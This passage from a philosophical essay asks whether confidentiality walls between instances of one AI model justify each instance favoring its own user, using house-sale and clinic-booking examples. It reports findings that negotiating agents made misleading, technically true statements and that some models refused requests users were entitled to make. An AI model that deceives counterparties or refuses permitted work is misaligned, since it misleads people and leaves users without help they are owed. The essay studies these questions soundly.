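# Self-Imposed Ignorance as a Justification for an AI's Partiality Toward Its Principals

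## How limited knowledge can justify serving one person first

A principal is a person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a lawyer's client or a home seller who hires an estate agent. Agents usually owe their principals some partiality, which means giving one person's interests more weight in action than the equal interests of others. AI models now do similar work. They can advise a house buyer, draft a tenant's complaint or prepare someone for a salary negotiation. The company that runs a model can start any number of instances, which are running copies of the model, each with its own conversation and memory. Two people on opposite sides of a dispute may therefore be consulting the same model without knowing it.

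Suppose two people dealing with each other are served by separate instances of the same model, and its makers have deliberately kept each instance from seeing what the other person types. Each instance then works for its own user and knows almost nothing about the other party. This ignorance seems to give it a reason to favor its user. Whether that reason is a good one depends on how ignorance could justify favoritism at all, which philosophers have mostly discussed in connection with parents, friends and fellow citizens.

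### The impartialist's puzzle

Utilitarians and Kantians both hold that everyone counts equally, yet almost everybody also thinks they owe more to their own children, friends or patients than to strangers. Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, illustrates the conflict with a story from the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin. Your house is on fire, and you have time to rescue either your mother or a great public benefactor who was visiting you. Godwin chose the benefactor, asking what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that could overturn an impartial judgment. Few people have been able to accept that choice as calmly as he did, and philosophers now mostly use the story to argue against his view.

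In the survey *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes four positions: partiality is indefensible, permitted but never required, required but never merely permitted, or sometimes merely permitted and sometimes required. An adviser's partiality seems to be required. A lawyer who quietly gave the other side's interests equal weight would wrong her client, even if she felt she was being fair.

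Partiality always leaves someone in a position to complain. Lange imagines a society of three people, A, B and C, who all owe one another the same general duties until A and B form a special relationship. A and B then owe each other more, and C may fairly ask why they should get the extra. Lange calls this the distributive objection. A defense of partiality ought to include something one could say to C.

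One kind of defense treats the relationship itself as morally weighty. Another treats favoritism as a good way of serving everybody. Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism and the Demands of Morality* has a character for each. Helen, asked why she helped Lisa, says that they are friends and that Lisa has done a lot for her. John, asked why he takes such good care of his wife, says that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that "I know Anne better than anyone else does". John's answer is a slightly chilling thing to hear from a husband, but from a professional adviser it would be perfectly natural. It is also the more promising model for an AI system, since a person may have started the conversation with her instance ten minutes ago, and there is not much of a relationship to appeal to. (Lange lists relationships with AI among the newly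 emerging topics in the field, so Helen's kind of answer may yet find defenders there.)

### Duties that somebody has handed out

Goodin asked why a government should put its own citizens first. His answer, which he called the assigned responsibility model, was that special duties are "distributed general duties". Everyone has duties toward everyone, and a community often fulfills those duties better by dividing them among particular agents. What people call a special duty is one agent's share.

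His leading example is a drowning swimmer. If only one person is near enough to help, the general duty to rescue falls on that person by circumstance. But there might be hundreds of people on the beach, with none related to the swimmer and none noticeably closer to her or stronger than the rest. If they all plunge in, they will get in each other's way, and several people may drown instead of one. Appointing a lifeguard solves this by turning everyone's general duty into the lifeguard's special duty. Unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent, everyone else does best to keep out of the way.

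Goodin argues that although there are good reasons for picking one lifeguard over another, such as swimming ability, the lifeguard's special responsibility comes wholly from the appointment, and "not at all from any facts about why they were appointed". An equally strong swimmer lying on a towel nearby does not share it. If the lifeguard proves useless, the community can appoint someone else, though Goodin says this is an issue for "another level" and "another forum". So the lifeguard has to work out what the role requires, but even if they get that right, whoever assigns the roles still has to ask whether the division makes sense.

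Why divide the work at all? Goodin gives three reasons:

- **Division of labor.** People who specialize in a task do it better than people who do a little of everything.
- **Information.** Goodin speaks of "lumpiness in the information required to do a good job", combined with limits on how much a person can process about many cases at once.
- **Processes that need an advocate.** A trial under the adversarial system presupposes that each side has its own champion. Goodin thinks something similar may be true of how children develop.

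Information is lumpy when it is useful only in large pieces. A doctor who has read one patient's whole file can treat that patient properly, but couldn't treat anyone after reading one page from each of forty files. Goodin's hospital is an example. If every doctor there divided the day equally among all the patients, every patient would be worse off than with a doctor of her own. He adds that a defendant does better with one lawyer throughout than with a different one from the common pool at each court date. Some doctors and lawyers are better than others, so it matters which one you get, but "any one is better than all at once."

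Only one of these reasons, the one about information, depends on what the agent does not know. The doctor may concentrate on her own list because she knows little about the patients on other lists and could not get to know them all well enough to be useful. This justification depends largely on her inability to learn about them. If she could quickly learn every patient's file, the hospital might still want to divide up the patients, but it would need a different reason.

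Goodin also sets a condition: a state is justified in pressing its own citizens' claims on the presumption that everyone else has a protector too. Only then will everybody be looked after when each state favors its own. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, he argues, all the staff physicians are jointly responsible for that patient, and none may say "not mine". Similarly, he thinks all-out advocacy for a client is proper only where nobody has to go without a lawyer.

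Goodin can therefore answer C by pointing out that C has an advocate too. He openly accepts that this answer works only if C does have one, and he thought the existing system of states met that condition so badly that putting compatriots first is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Special Obligations Objection*, interpret the model the same way. They argue that it makes good sense of parents looking after their own children, but that once it is clear that nobody is providing for some orphans or refugees, their full moral status requires the rest of us to look for a remedy.

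### Helping the people one knows best

Critics of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, object that a person who lived by it could hardly spend her life on family and friends. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Frank Jackson (1991) replied that she could, because people predict the effects of their actions much better when those effects fall on a small group they know well.

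The reply rests on a view about what a moral theory may ask of anyone. In passages that Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes from him, Jackson insists that a guide to action has to be "present to the agent's mind", and that when we act we have to use what we have at the time, not what we might find out later or what someone else happens to know. So the agent should pick the act with the highest expected value:

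$$EV(a)=\sum_i P(o_i\mid a)\,V(o_i)$$

Here the $o_i$ are the possible outcomes of act $a$, $V$ is how good each outcome is, and $P$ is how likely the agent thinks it is. $V$ is impartial, meaning a benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so all the favoritism comes from $P$.

Suppose an adviser has a free hour and could spend it on a client she knows well or on a stranger. She cares about them equally. She has a 90% chance of producing a benefit worth 10 units for the client, but only a 50% chance of producing the same benefit for the stranger, because she would be guessing at what he needs. The expected benefit is 9 units for the client and 5 for the stranger, so she should help the client. If she learned as much about the stranger as she knows about the client, his expected benefit would rise to 9 and she would lose her reason for preferring the client. If the stranger's benefit would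 also be slightly larger, say 11 units, his expected benefit would be 9.9 and she should help him instead.

That result is quite general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* classes duties with this sort of basis as only derivatively special. On this view, everyone has the same underlying duty to do the most good, and people owe different things to different others only because their "causal and epistemic position" (their powers and knowledge) differs. When that position changes, so do their duties. An agent whose only underlying duty is to do the most good, offered a choice between x units of good for a friend and x+1 for a stranger, ought to choose the stranger, unless doing so would cause longer-term damage to the friendship, her character or the practice of friendship.

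As Heydari Fard reads Jackson, the probabilities in his formula are those the agent actually holds, whether or not she ought to hold them. Heydari Fard thinks this is too lenient, and argues that a decision can be rational on the agent's information and still be blameworthy. In her example, a woman's watch disappears from an office where she knows none of the six people present, and she relies on national crime figures to conclude that the one Black person among them took it. It seems clear that she has done something wrong, whatever one makes of the statistics. The case concerns prejudice, and it would be a stretch to apply it directly to advisers, but it is a reason not to infer too quickly that someone who reasoned well with the information she had is blameless.

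Others doubt the factual side of the argument. Brian Weatherson's blog post *Consequentialisms* (2003) describes Jackson as making bold claims for the "moral efficiency" of everyone looking after their own friends and family. It then gives a case from the philosopher Jamie Dreier, in which a hundred parents stand on a beach and a hundred children need rescuing. If each parent goes for his or her own child, 98 children live, but 99 live if each goes for the child in most danger. One reader objected in the comments that nobody on the beach could know those totals, which seems right and somewhat supports Jackson. A parent who can see her own child clearly and the rest only as heads in the water has a decent reason to swim to her own. Much of that reason would disappear if someone in a watchtower with a loudspeaker could direct each parent to the child in most danger.

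For Jackson, an agent's reason to serve one person first changes as soon as her information does. But in Goodin's model, someone who learns something new keeps her assigned role, and whoever assigned it should be the first to respond to the discovery.

### One model on both sides

Ana is selling her house and will take no less than £300,000. Ben wants to buy it and will pay up to £320,000. They happen to ask the same AI model for advice, but a separate instance advises each of them. Ana has told her instance her minimum and Ben has told his instance his maximum. Neither instance has the other side's figure.

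Any price between the two limits suits both of them better than no sale. At a price $p$, measured against their limits, Ana gains $p - 300{,}000$ and Ben gains $320{,}000 - p$, which always add up to £20,000. At £310,000 they gain £10,000 each; at £318,000 Ana gains £18,000 and Ben £2,000. Any extra money that Ana's instance wins for her through skillful advice therefore comes from Ben. If a pound is worth the same to both, an impartial observer who considers only total benefit has no reason to prefer one of these prices to another, and the only bad result is that the sale falls through.

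Partial advice can also leave both of them worse off. If Ana's instance tells her to hold out for £325,000 while Ben's tells him never to go above £295,000, they may lose the deal and the £20,000 with it. Chappell and Meissner recount a related puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two parents who cannot communicate can each either give their own child a small benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a larger one. Whatever the other parent does, each does better by their own child by choosing the small benefit, so both children end up with less than they could have had. Haggling over a house differs in that neither side gains by wrecking a good deal, but two agents who each look after their own side and cannot see the other may still serve their own side badly.

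If Ana and Ben each had a human adviser, the advisers' ignorance would need no special explanation. Ben's limit would be in his adviser's head or filing cabinet, and Ana's adviser could learn it only by being told. With two instances of one model, however, the company running the model could copy Ben's conversation into the memory of Ana's instance, or give both conversations to a single instance, which would immediately see the overlap between £300,000 and £320,000. This is pooling, which means letting what one principal discloses inform how other principals are served. It would require no meeting and no briefing of a second expert, because the instance that reads both conversations has the same skills as an instance that reads one.

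A model can still take in only so much text at a time, and running it costs money, so nobody could usefully feed every user's conversations to every instance. Goodin's point about information therefore still applies to a model's users as a whole, but hardly to two people and one house, because the crucial facts there are just two numbers.

Of Goodin's other reasons, specialization gives little support here because the two instances are equally good at everything, though running them side by side may save time. The need for an advocate is a stronger reason. Bargaining may work properly only when each side has one, and Ana might never have mentioned £300,000 to an adviser she thought might also be working for Ben. If so, the advisers would have a reason to be partial even if they knew everything. The coverage condition is met, at least between Ana and Ben, because each has an equally able protector.

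Pooling information could also do harm. If Ana's instance were given Ben's £320,000 limit and no information went the other way, Ana could hold out for £319,000 and collect nearly the whole gain. A confidentiality wall protects Ben from this. It is a technical or organizational barrier that keeps what one principal discloses from those serving another. There are several kinds of wall, but someone has to decide to put up each one.

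Jackson's argument still seems to cover Ana's instance, which can act only on Ana's figure because it has no other. Goodin's also covers it in a way, since the instance has been assigned to look after Ana, and a lifeguard can do the job without reopening the question of why the town has lifeguards. But the people who built the wall between the two instances know that the same model is advising both sides, and they could have let the instances share their figures. A doctor's ignorance of the patients down the corridor comes largely from the limits of a human mind, which no hospital chose. The builders did choose the wall and could choose differently, which invites the objection that the ignorance is too convenient to justify each instance in favoring its own side.

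## What confidentiality walls keep from an AI model, and who decides

Ana's instance does not know that Ben will pay up to £320,000, and the worry is that somebody arranged this. Self-imposed ignorance is a lack of knowledge that results from a choice by the agent or its designers. This definition covers both innocent and suspicious cases, and it does not specify who "the agent" is when a company runs many copies of one model.

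### Four ways of not knowing

In the simplest case, Ana's instance never receives Ben's limit. Nothing Ben typed reaches its conversation or memory, and it has no tool that could fetch his words.

Alternatively, the company could give one instance both conversations and tell it to advise Ana as if it had read only hers. If the instance followed that instruction, Ana would get the same advice as before. But the instance would know Ben's limit, so it would have to justify favoring Ana by citing the order rather than ignorance.

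The instance might also be able to look and not do so. Suppose it had a search tool that covered other users' conversations, and a query for Ana's address would bring up Ben's conversation. If it never runs the query, it doesn't know his limit, but it could find out in about a second.

Finally, the instance might suspect something and avoid confirming it. Suppose Ana pastes in an email from Ben that reads a lot like the instance's own drafting, and the instance avoids any question that might reveal whether he is using the same model. Unlike in the search case, the instance has grounds to suspect a particular fact, and it holds back because of that suspicion. Lawyers call this willful blindness, and the law often treats it as knowledge.

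An agent that doesn't look, or that avoids confirming a suspicion, chooses its own ignorance. But an agent may also never receive a fact without anyone having chosen to keep it away, as when a doctor doesn't know about the patients in the next town. The ignorance of Ana's instance is self-imposed only because someone built a confidentiality wall.

### Instance, model and company

Whether "the AI" knows Ben's limit also depends on what the term refers to. It could refer to at least three things: the instance, the trained model, or the company. The trained model is the large set of numbers, called weights, that training produced and every instance runs on. The company here means its staff and whatever they can retrieve from its servers.

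Ana's instance has never received the figure, and the trained model does not contain it. Ben's messages pass through the same weights as Ana's, but ordinary use does not change those weights. The figure could therefore get into the model only if the company later trained on Ben's conversation, and by then the house would probably have sold.

The company, by contrast, stores both conversations, so an employee with the right permissions could compare the £300,000 and the £320,000. Most likely nobody has, and nobody has noticed that these two users are dealing with each other. The company could look but doesn't, though it knows in a general way that some of its users must be on opposite sides of the same deal.

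Ana's instance did not choose its ignorance, since it did not exist until she opened the conversation, and it cannot lift the wall. The company chose to impose the wall and could lift it at any time. A junior clerk whose employer locks up the other clients' files is in a somewhat similar position to the instance, although the clerk could ask questions or resign. If the company and its instances count as one agent, that agent has imposed ignorance on part of itself. If they count as several agents, the company has imposed ignorance on the instances, and "self-imposed" fits only because the definition includes choices by designers.

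### What the developers promise

For most users, the wall consists of separate conversations and separate memories, which are notes the system carries from one conversation to the next. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both tie each stored memory to one account and make it unavailable to all others. Mem0, a memory service for AI agents, keeps all its users' memories in the same databases and labels them by user, so that a search under one user's label never returns another's notes. Removing this kind of wall would presumably only require changing how the system searches.

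Other promises limit which employees may see users' conversations. Anthropic tells consumer users that by default its employees cannot access their conversations, unless the user agrees to share them as feedback or a review is needed to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI restricts access to authorized staff who need it for their work, and logs every access. The purposes it lists include user support, legal matters and improving its models, though users can opt out of the last.

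The company also limits how long it keeps the text. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved conversations stay in an account until the user deletes them, and the company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has to keep them longer for legal or security reasons. So the company still has the text while Ben and Ana are haggling, but if Ben deletes his conversation once the sale is over, then after about a month the company will normally no longer be able to learn his limit.

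Anthropic also encrypts conversations in transit and in storage. This protects Ben from anyone who intercepts his messages or steals a disk. But Anthropic can evidently still decrypt the messages, since it can review conversations to enforce its rules.

The model itself might learn something from users' conversations if it is trained on them. For users who allow this, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that the company detaches the text from the user's ID before anyone reviews it, limits access to a small number of staff, and filters or obscures sensitive data. If this works, a later model might learn something about how buyers set their limits without learning that Ben's was £320,000.

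When an employer provides the account, employee and employer are on the same side of the confidentiality wall. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, records a change in May 2026 that lets a workspace's administrators view, export and delete any user's conversations in that workspace. An employee who uses such an account to prepare for a salary negotiation may be revealing her plans to her employer.

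### Reading one file closes another

Computer scientists worked out a precise rule for walls of this kind decades before today's AI models existed. In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, set out to formalize the barriers that financial firms use when they advise competing companies. Their system sorts files by the company they concern, and then groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. An analyst may open a file $r$ only if, for every file $c$ she has already opened,

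$$x_c \neq x_r \quad\text{or}\quad y_c = y_r,$$

where $x$ is a file's conflict class and $y$ is the company it concerns. In other words, the new file must belong to a different line of business or to a company whose files she has already seen.

A new analyst may open any file first. If she opens the file of Oil Company A or Oil Company B, the system closes the other's file to her but leaves the banks' files open. Another rule restricts copying, because otherwise she could paste A's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague who works for B might read them.

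Each analyst can therefore see at most one company in each class, so a firm needs at least as many analysts as its largest class has companies. A bank has to pay those analysts, but the requirement hardly matters to an AI company, which can start another instance whenever another competitor turns up.

The AI case is harder to reconcile with Brewer and Nash's warning that the rule must apply to a human user, and not to each combination of a user and a program. Otherwise, someone could read both competitors' files by opening them in different programs. If each instance counts as an analyst, the arrangement between Ana and Ben satisfies the rule. But if the model is the analyst and its instances are programs it runs, the arrangement looks like the evasion Brewer and Nash were trying to prevent. The instances seem more like separate analysts, because the evasion does harm by letting one person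 see both files, and neither Ana's instance nor Ben's ever has both.

The rule also requires someone to know who is competing with whom. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) recounts Lin's 1989 objection that conflicts do not always sort into neat classes. Two readers can each have a conflict of interest with an author without having one with each other. Ana might be at odds with Ben over the house and with her employer over her pay, while Ben and the employer have nothing to do with each other. To close only the conflicting files, an AI company would have to work out who is dealing with whom, which it could hardly do without examining their conversations. Separating every account from every other avoids this problem, but it also keeps apart many people who have no conflict.

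### Ignorance as a design choice

Some recent systems put walls between agents that work for the same person or on the same task. One such system started from OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents in which one agent talks to several people through different messaging channels and uses one shared memory for all of them. Something the owner says in private about his health can therefore come up when his manager asks about scheduling. In a case study, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) splits such an agent into four, one each for the owner, his manager, his project team and an outside client. Each has its own files and memory. The researchers opened four of the twelve routes by which one agent could question another.

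They then had the manager's agent ask whether the owner, Alex, was free that week. Alex's personal agent drafted an answer that mentioned doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed pitch. A separate program checked the draft against the researchers' rules and blocked it, and a second draft gave only the times when he was unavailable. The manager's agent never received the reasons, but the personal agent had them all along and depended on the check to avoid revealing them. The check used a language model to judge the wording, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss things. Under a firmer rule, a vice president had to approve any answer to the client's questions about an unreleased product before it was sent, so in that case the vice president clearly decided what the client could be told.

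Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against the sources, and a third, the Critic, judges the argument without seeing the sources. The Critic has no function for retrieving source documents, so no instruction could make it consult them unless someone modified the system. It is kept from the sources because a reader who knows that evidence exists may not notice that the draft never presents it. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, and quality scores rose by about 79% on average between first submission and acceptance. Waites presents these figures as observations from a working system, with no comparison group, so they do not show that the Critic's ignorance caused the improvement. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's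 direction. Still, the design is a useful example of ignorance that someone chose for a reason unrelated to favoritism.

A wall can also let limited information through. In *L3M* (2026), one agent can read a project's private files but has no network connection, while another can search the internet, and the two communicate only by mail. If the letters have a fixed size, the searching agent can never reveal more of the private files than a letter could hold, provided that nothing else, such as the timing of the letters, carries information. The system does not yet enforce such a limit. A size limit would help protect a large secret, but Ben's six-digit number would fit in almost any letter.

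### Bargaining with the same model on both sides

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how two instances of the same model, one as buyer and one as seller, negotiate when they do or don't know each other's price limits. It reports 1,600 negotiations similar to Ana and Ben's, but over groceries and household goods instead of a house. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint, and if six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing. The researchers tested five models under four conditions, with 80 trials per model in each: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An uninformed side knew only the range in which the other's limit lay.

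Ignorance on both sides did little harm. Every model reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition. When neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the available gain 53% to 47% in the buyer's favor, and GPT-5.5 split it 56% to 44% in the seller's. However, the setup made agreement easier than it would be for Ana and Ben. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and both sides could tell this from the ranges they were given, whereas Ana's instance has no information about whether Ben can afford her minimum.

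When only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side did better in all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller who knew the buyer's limit got 29% of the gain, and the uninformed buyer got 70%. On a gain of £20,000, that would leave Ana with less than £6,000. Uninformed agents opened with bold offers, while informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. These results give little support to the fear that Ana's instance, if it ran on one of these models, would use Ben's limit to take nearly all of the gain.

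Relying on this would be unwise. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible as a buyer. In trials where it alone knew both limits, prices moved in its favor by about 45% of the available gain. This was the largest shift in any condition, though the model had also trained in that condition.

How the agents talked matters more for the argument about partiality. The researchers had GPT-5.2, one of the five models they tested, rate the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Agents that knew both limits while their opponents did not averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly means misleading statements that were technically true. When neither side was informed, the averages ran from about 1.0 to 1.8. So agents that knew the other side's limit were at least as willing to mislead for their own side as agents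 that didn't. They were partial because their instructions made one of them the buyer and the other the seller, and telling them more did not make them neutral. If Ana's instance resembles them, the wall might help justify its partiality but does not produce it.

### One model that hears everyone

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which a single agent reads what every user sends and has to decide what to tell each of them. They describe the agent's task as choosing the action $a$ that maximizes

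$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a),$$

within rules about who may give orders and who may learn what. $U_i$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that someone outside the system has given to that user.

Under the formula, an instance that gave Ana and Ben equal weights would, like the impartial observer, want the sale to go through and have no view on the price. Ana's instance in effect gives Ana a weight of one and Ben a weight of zero. The decision to assign the instance to Ana sets those weights, and the wall only keeps Ben's information from the instance. In Jackson's account, by contrast, everyone's weight is equal and all the favoritism comes from what the agent knows.

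Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. In one task the model guarded something sensitive, such as a salary database that a human resources director could consult and an engineer could not, and some of the simulated users lied about their authority. The researchers scored each model out of 100 for privacy, meaning that it kept information from people who had no right to it, and for utility, meaning that it helped people who did:

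| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.3 did well on both, but several of the models that best protected private information did so partly by refusing people who were entitled to answers. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people from one shared memory in settings such as clinics and households, also found current agents far from reliable.

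Agents with only one principal face a similar difficulty. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models a principal's private facts, such as the lowest price she would accept for her car, and had them deal with someone who kept pressing for those facts. Nine of the models failed their principal in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, including some from the principal herself.

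An agent ordered to keep a secret is a poor substitute for one that never received it. The more of Ben's information reaches Ana's instance, the less that instance's ignorance can justify favoring her.

Yang and colleagues also had the models arrange meetings for several people. GLM-5.3, the best at this task, found a suitable time in 85.2% of cases when participants shared their full availability, and in 75.0% when they shared only part of it. Withholding information left some groups without a meeting even though the participants all wanted the same thing.

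## The bootstrapping objection: can a chosen limit justify what follows from it?

Ana's instance cannot see Ben's figure because the company built a confidentiality wall between them. If the company then defends the instance's partiality by pointing out that it could not see Ben's side, a critic may answer that the company arranged this itself. The bootstrapping objection is the charge that a limit one chose, and could remove, cannot justify the conduct it makes necessary. Set out in steps, it runs:

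1. An instance may favor its principal only because it cannot weigh everyone's interests.
2. It cannot weigh them because of the wall.
3. The designers chose the wall and could remove it.
4. A limit that one chose and could remove does not justify the conduct it makes necessary.

So the instance's partiality is unjustified.

This argument has a gap. Premise 4 is about someone who chooses a limit and then acts under it, but here the designers made the choice and the instance does the acting. The critic has to either treat the company and its instances as one agent or explain why the designers' choice should count against an instance that had no part in it.

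### Where the name comes from

Philosophers of action use the image of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps to object to the view that intentions provide reasons. Suppose you have no reason to learn the accordion but decide to learn it anyway. If the decision gave you a reason, you could make any foolish plan sensible just by adopting it. According to Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Michael Bratman and John Broome reject the view on these grounds, while some other philosophers think that intentions do provide reasons, at least to break ties. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that the objection fails in all its versions.

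That dispute does not settle the one about walls, because a wall changes what an instance can find out, whereas deciding to learn the accordion changes only what you intend. Ana's instance lacks Ben's figure, and the question is what its ignorance excuses.

The legal theorists Finkelstein and Katz (2008) use the word in a closer sense in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*. They start from the rule that a homeowner may not kill a thief just to save a television. But perhaps he may threaten to, since a threat that works harms nobody. Perhaps he may also back up the threat with a spring gun that fires automatically, provided he warns people about it. And if the gun may shoot the thief, it is hard to see why the homeowner may not do so himself. Each step looks plausible, yet together they permit the killing that the rule forbade. Finkelstein and Katz find no clearly faulty step, and they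 end up willing to accept some arguments of this kind, provided the interest being protected justifies the whole plan, including both the threat and the shooting. A nuclear threat against people who walk on one's lawn would fail that test.

### Does the partiality depend on ignorance?

Premise 1 is false wherever an instance has some other good reason to favor its principal, such as Goodin's specialization or need for an advocate. The need for an advocate seems to apply to Ana and Ben. If Ana had a human lawyer who overheard Ben tell a friend in a café that he would go up to £320,000, the lawyer would know enough to weigh both sides' interests. People might disagree about whether she could use what she had heard, but hardly anyone would say that she now had to become neutral and recommend £310,000. She would still be on Ana's side because she had taken Ana on as a client.

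Other tasks have no role for advocates. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left this week, and its website gives the slot to whoever clicks first. Carl has an itchy rash. Dora has had a cough for two months and is losing weight. Both ask the same AI model to book for them, and Carl's instance clicks half a second before Dora's. Nobody designed the booking page to produce a fair result through competition, and specialization is irrelevant because both instances are equally good at filling in forms. An instance that had read both conversations would have had a strong reason to leave the slot for Dora, or at least to ask Carl whether he could wait. Almost the only defense of Carl's instance is that it didn't know about Dora.

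Premise 1 therefore holds for Carl and Dora but probably not for Ana and Ben. The objection is a much bigger problem for Jackson's defense of partiality, which rests on what the agent knows, than for the advocate's role.

### Is the wall to blame, and could the designers remove it?

Without the wall, Carl's instance could have learned about Dora if the company had a way to notice that both wanted the same appointment. It would still have known nothing about patients who telephoned the clinic or used another company's model. So Premise 2 is true of only some of the people whose interests the instance fails to weigh. A defender of the wall might say that an instance that will always be ignorant of most people may as well be ignorant of a few more. Dora could fairly answer that she was one of the people it could have known about, and that her condition was worse than Carl's.

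The designers chose the wall, but whether they could remove it depends partly on what the company has promised. If the company told Dora that nobody else's instance would see what she typed, it cannot now open that conversation to Carl's instance without breaking its word, though it could announce a different policy for future conversations. The critic will add that the company also chose to make the promise, so the promise is another self-imposed limit and cannot settle the matter. If a law required the wall, the company could say that it had no choice, and premise 3 would be false, though one could then ask the same question about the legislators.

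### Making oneself unable

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. A defender of the wall could start from the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if she can. Carl's instance cannot weigh Dora's interests, so it is not true that it ought to.

But people sometimes make themselves unable to do what they should. In a case that the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published in 1984, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a movie theater 65 minutes from their meeting place. From then on he cannot arrive on time. If Adams calls at six, Brown may naturally tell him that he ought to be there by now, even if Brown knows where he is. It would be odd if Adams could cancel his duty to Brown by going to a movie.

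Sinnott-Armstrong and three colleagues later tested a version of the case on ordinary people (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016, *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*). Adams has promised to have lunch with Brown at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one story he sets out at 11:30 and his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both and said how far they agreed that, at 11:45, Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when he had stayed at home on purpose. In a follow-up with similar stories in which the agent was not at fault, judgments about what he ought to do were significantly correlated with judgments of blame, but not with judgments of what he could do.

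Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, found even less support for the principle. In their first experiment, Walter has promised to pick up Brown at the airport but is in a serious car accident. Participants chose among four statements about whether he was obligated to pick Brown up and whether he was able to, and 80% chose the one that called him obligated but unable. When clinical depression stopped him instead, 88% chose that statement. In a second experiment, a playground safety worker sees broken glass but has a sudden paralysis or panic attack. Depending on the version, between 88% and 98% answered that he had a duty to pick up the glass, or ought to, but could not.

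The two sets of results do not fully agree. Henne and colleagues think that people drop the "ought" when the person is not at fault, yet nothing in Walter's story suggests that the accident was his fault, and most people still called him obligated. The form of the question may explain some of the difference. Someone who thinks that Walter's promise still matters, although he obviously can't keep it, could choose an option that said so, whereas participants in the Adams study had to say whether something was "still true" at a particular minute. Even so, a modest majority of the people who read that Adams stayed home on purpose thought that he had not escaped his duty by making himself unable to perform it. Surveys cannot prove what anyone's duties are, but these make it harder to claim that the principle is part of what "ought" means.

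Defenders of "ought implies can" often reply that Adams breached his duty earlier, when he failed to leave at 11:30. On their account, by 11:45 it is no longer true that he ought to be with Brown at noon, but he has already wronged Brown and owes him a telephone call and an apology.

Southwood, in *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"*, doubts that the usual replies succeed and offers a related principle instead. In Southwood's example, a borrower burns a friend's prized first edition of Newton and can never return it. Perhaps he still ought to return it, but doing so cannot be "the thing to do" now, because someone deciding what to do can sensibly ask only about acts that are open to him. In the clinic case, Carl's instance could never weigh Dora's needs, and booking the slot for Carl may well have been the thing for it to do. But the designers can take down the wall, so they face a different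 decision about whether to keep it.

Perhaps the appointment *ought* to have gone to Dora, regardless of who could have brought that about. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, argues that something can be obligatory without being obligatory for anyone. In one example, a company's tax return is due at 5 p.m., but the computer network crashes at 4:55. It may still be obligatory that the return be filed, even though filing it is no longer obligatory for the accountant or anyone else. If so, an instance's innocence does not prove that things went as they should. In Dora's case, however, the company could have changed the result by letting the model take both patients into account.

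The comparison with Adams is weak because Adams had promised Brown lunch, while the company never promised Dora that it would compare her symptoms with Carl's. It may have promised her nearly the opposite. This difference matters because, in another of the experiments that Henne and colleagues describe, participants said that an agent ought to do the impossible only when he was to blame for his inability and had already had a moral obligation. Without a promise, the critic has to rely on a general duty to give everyone's interests equal weight, and it is far from obvious that such a duty requires a company to read one customer's medical worries to serve another. Self-inflicted inability does not excuse a breach of duty, but the critic must first show that the designers had a duty that the wall kept them from fulfilling.

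### Defenses that people contrive for themselves

Criminal lawyers have many cases about people who create their own excuses. In Robinson (1985), *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, a defective muffler on a man's camper starts a forest fire, and he burns a strip of land as a firebreak. Burning somebody's land is normally arson, but the law generally allows a person to do a small harm to prevent a much larger one. Some American states at the time would have denied him this defense because he had helped to cause the emergency, even if he was not at fault. In another version, a man starts the forest fire deliberately so that he will have to burn his enemy's farm to save a town.

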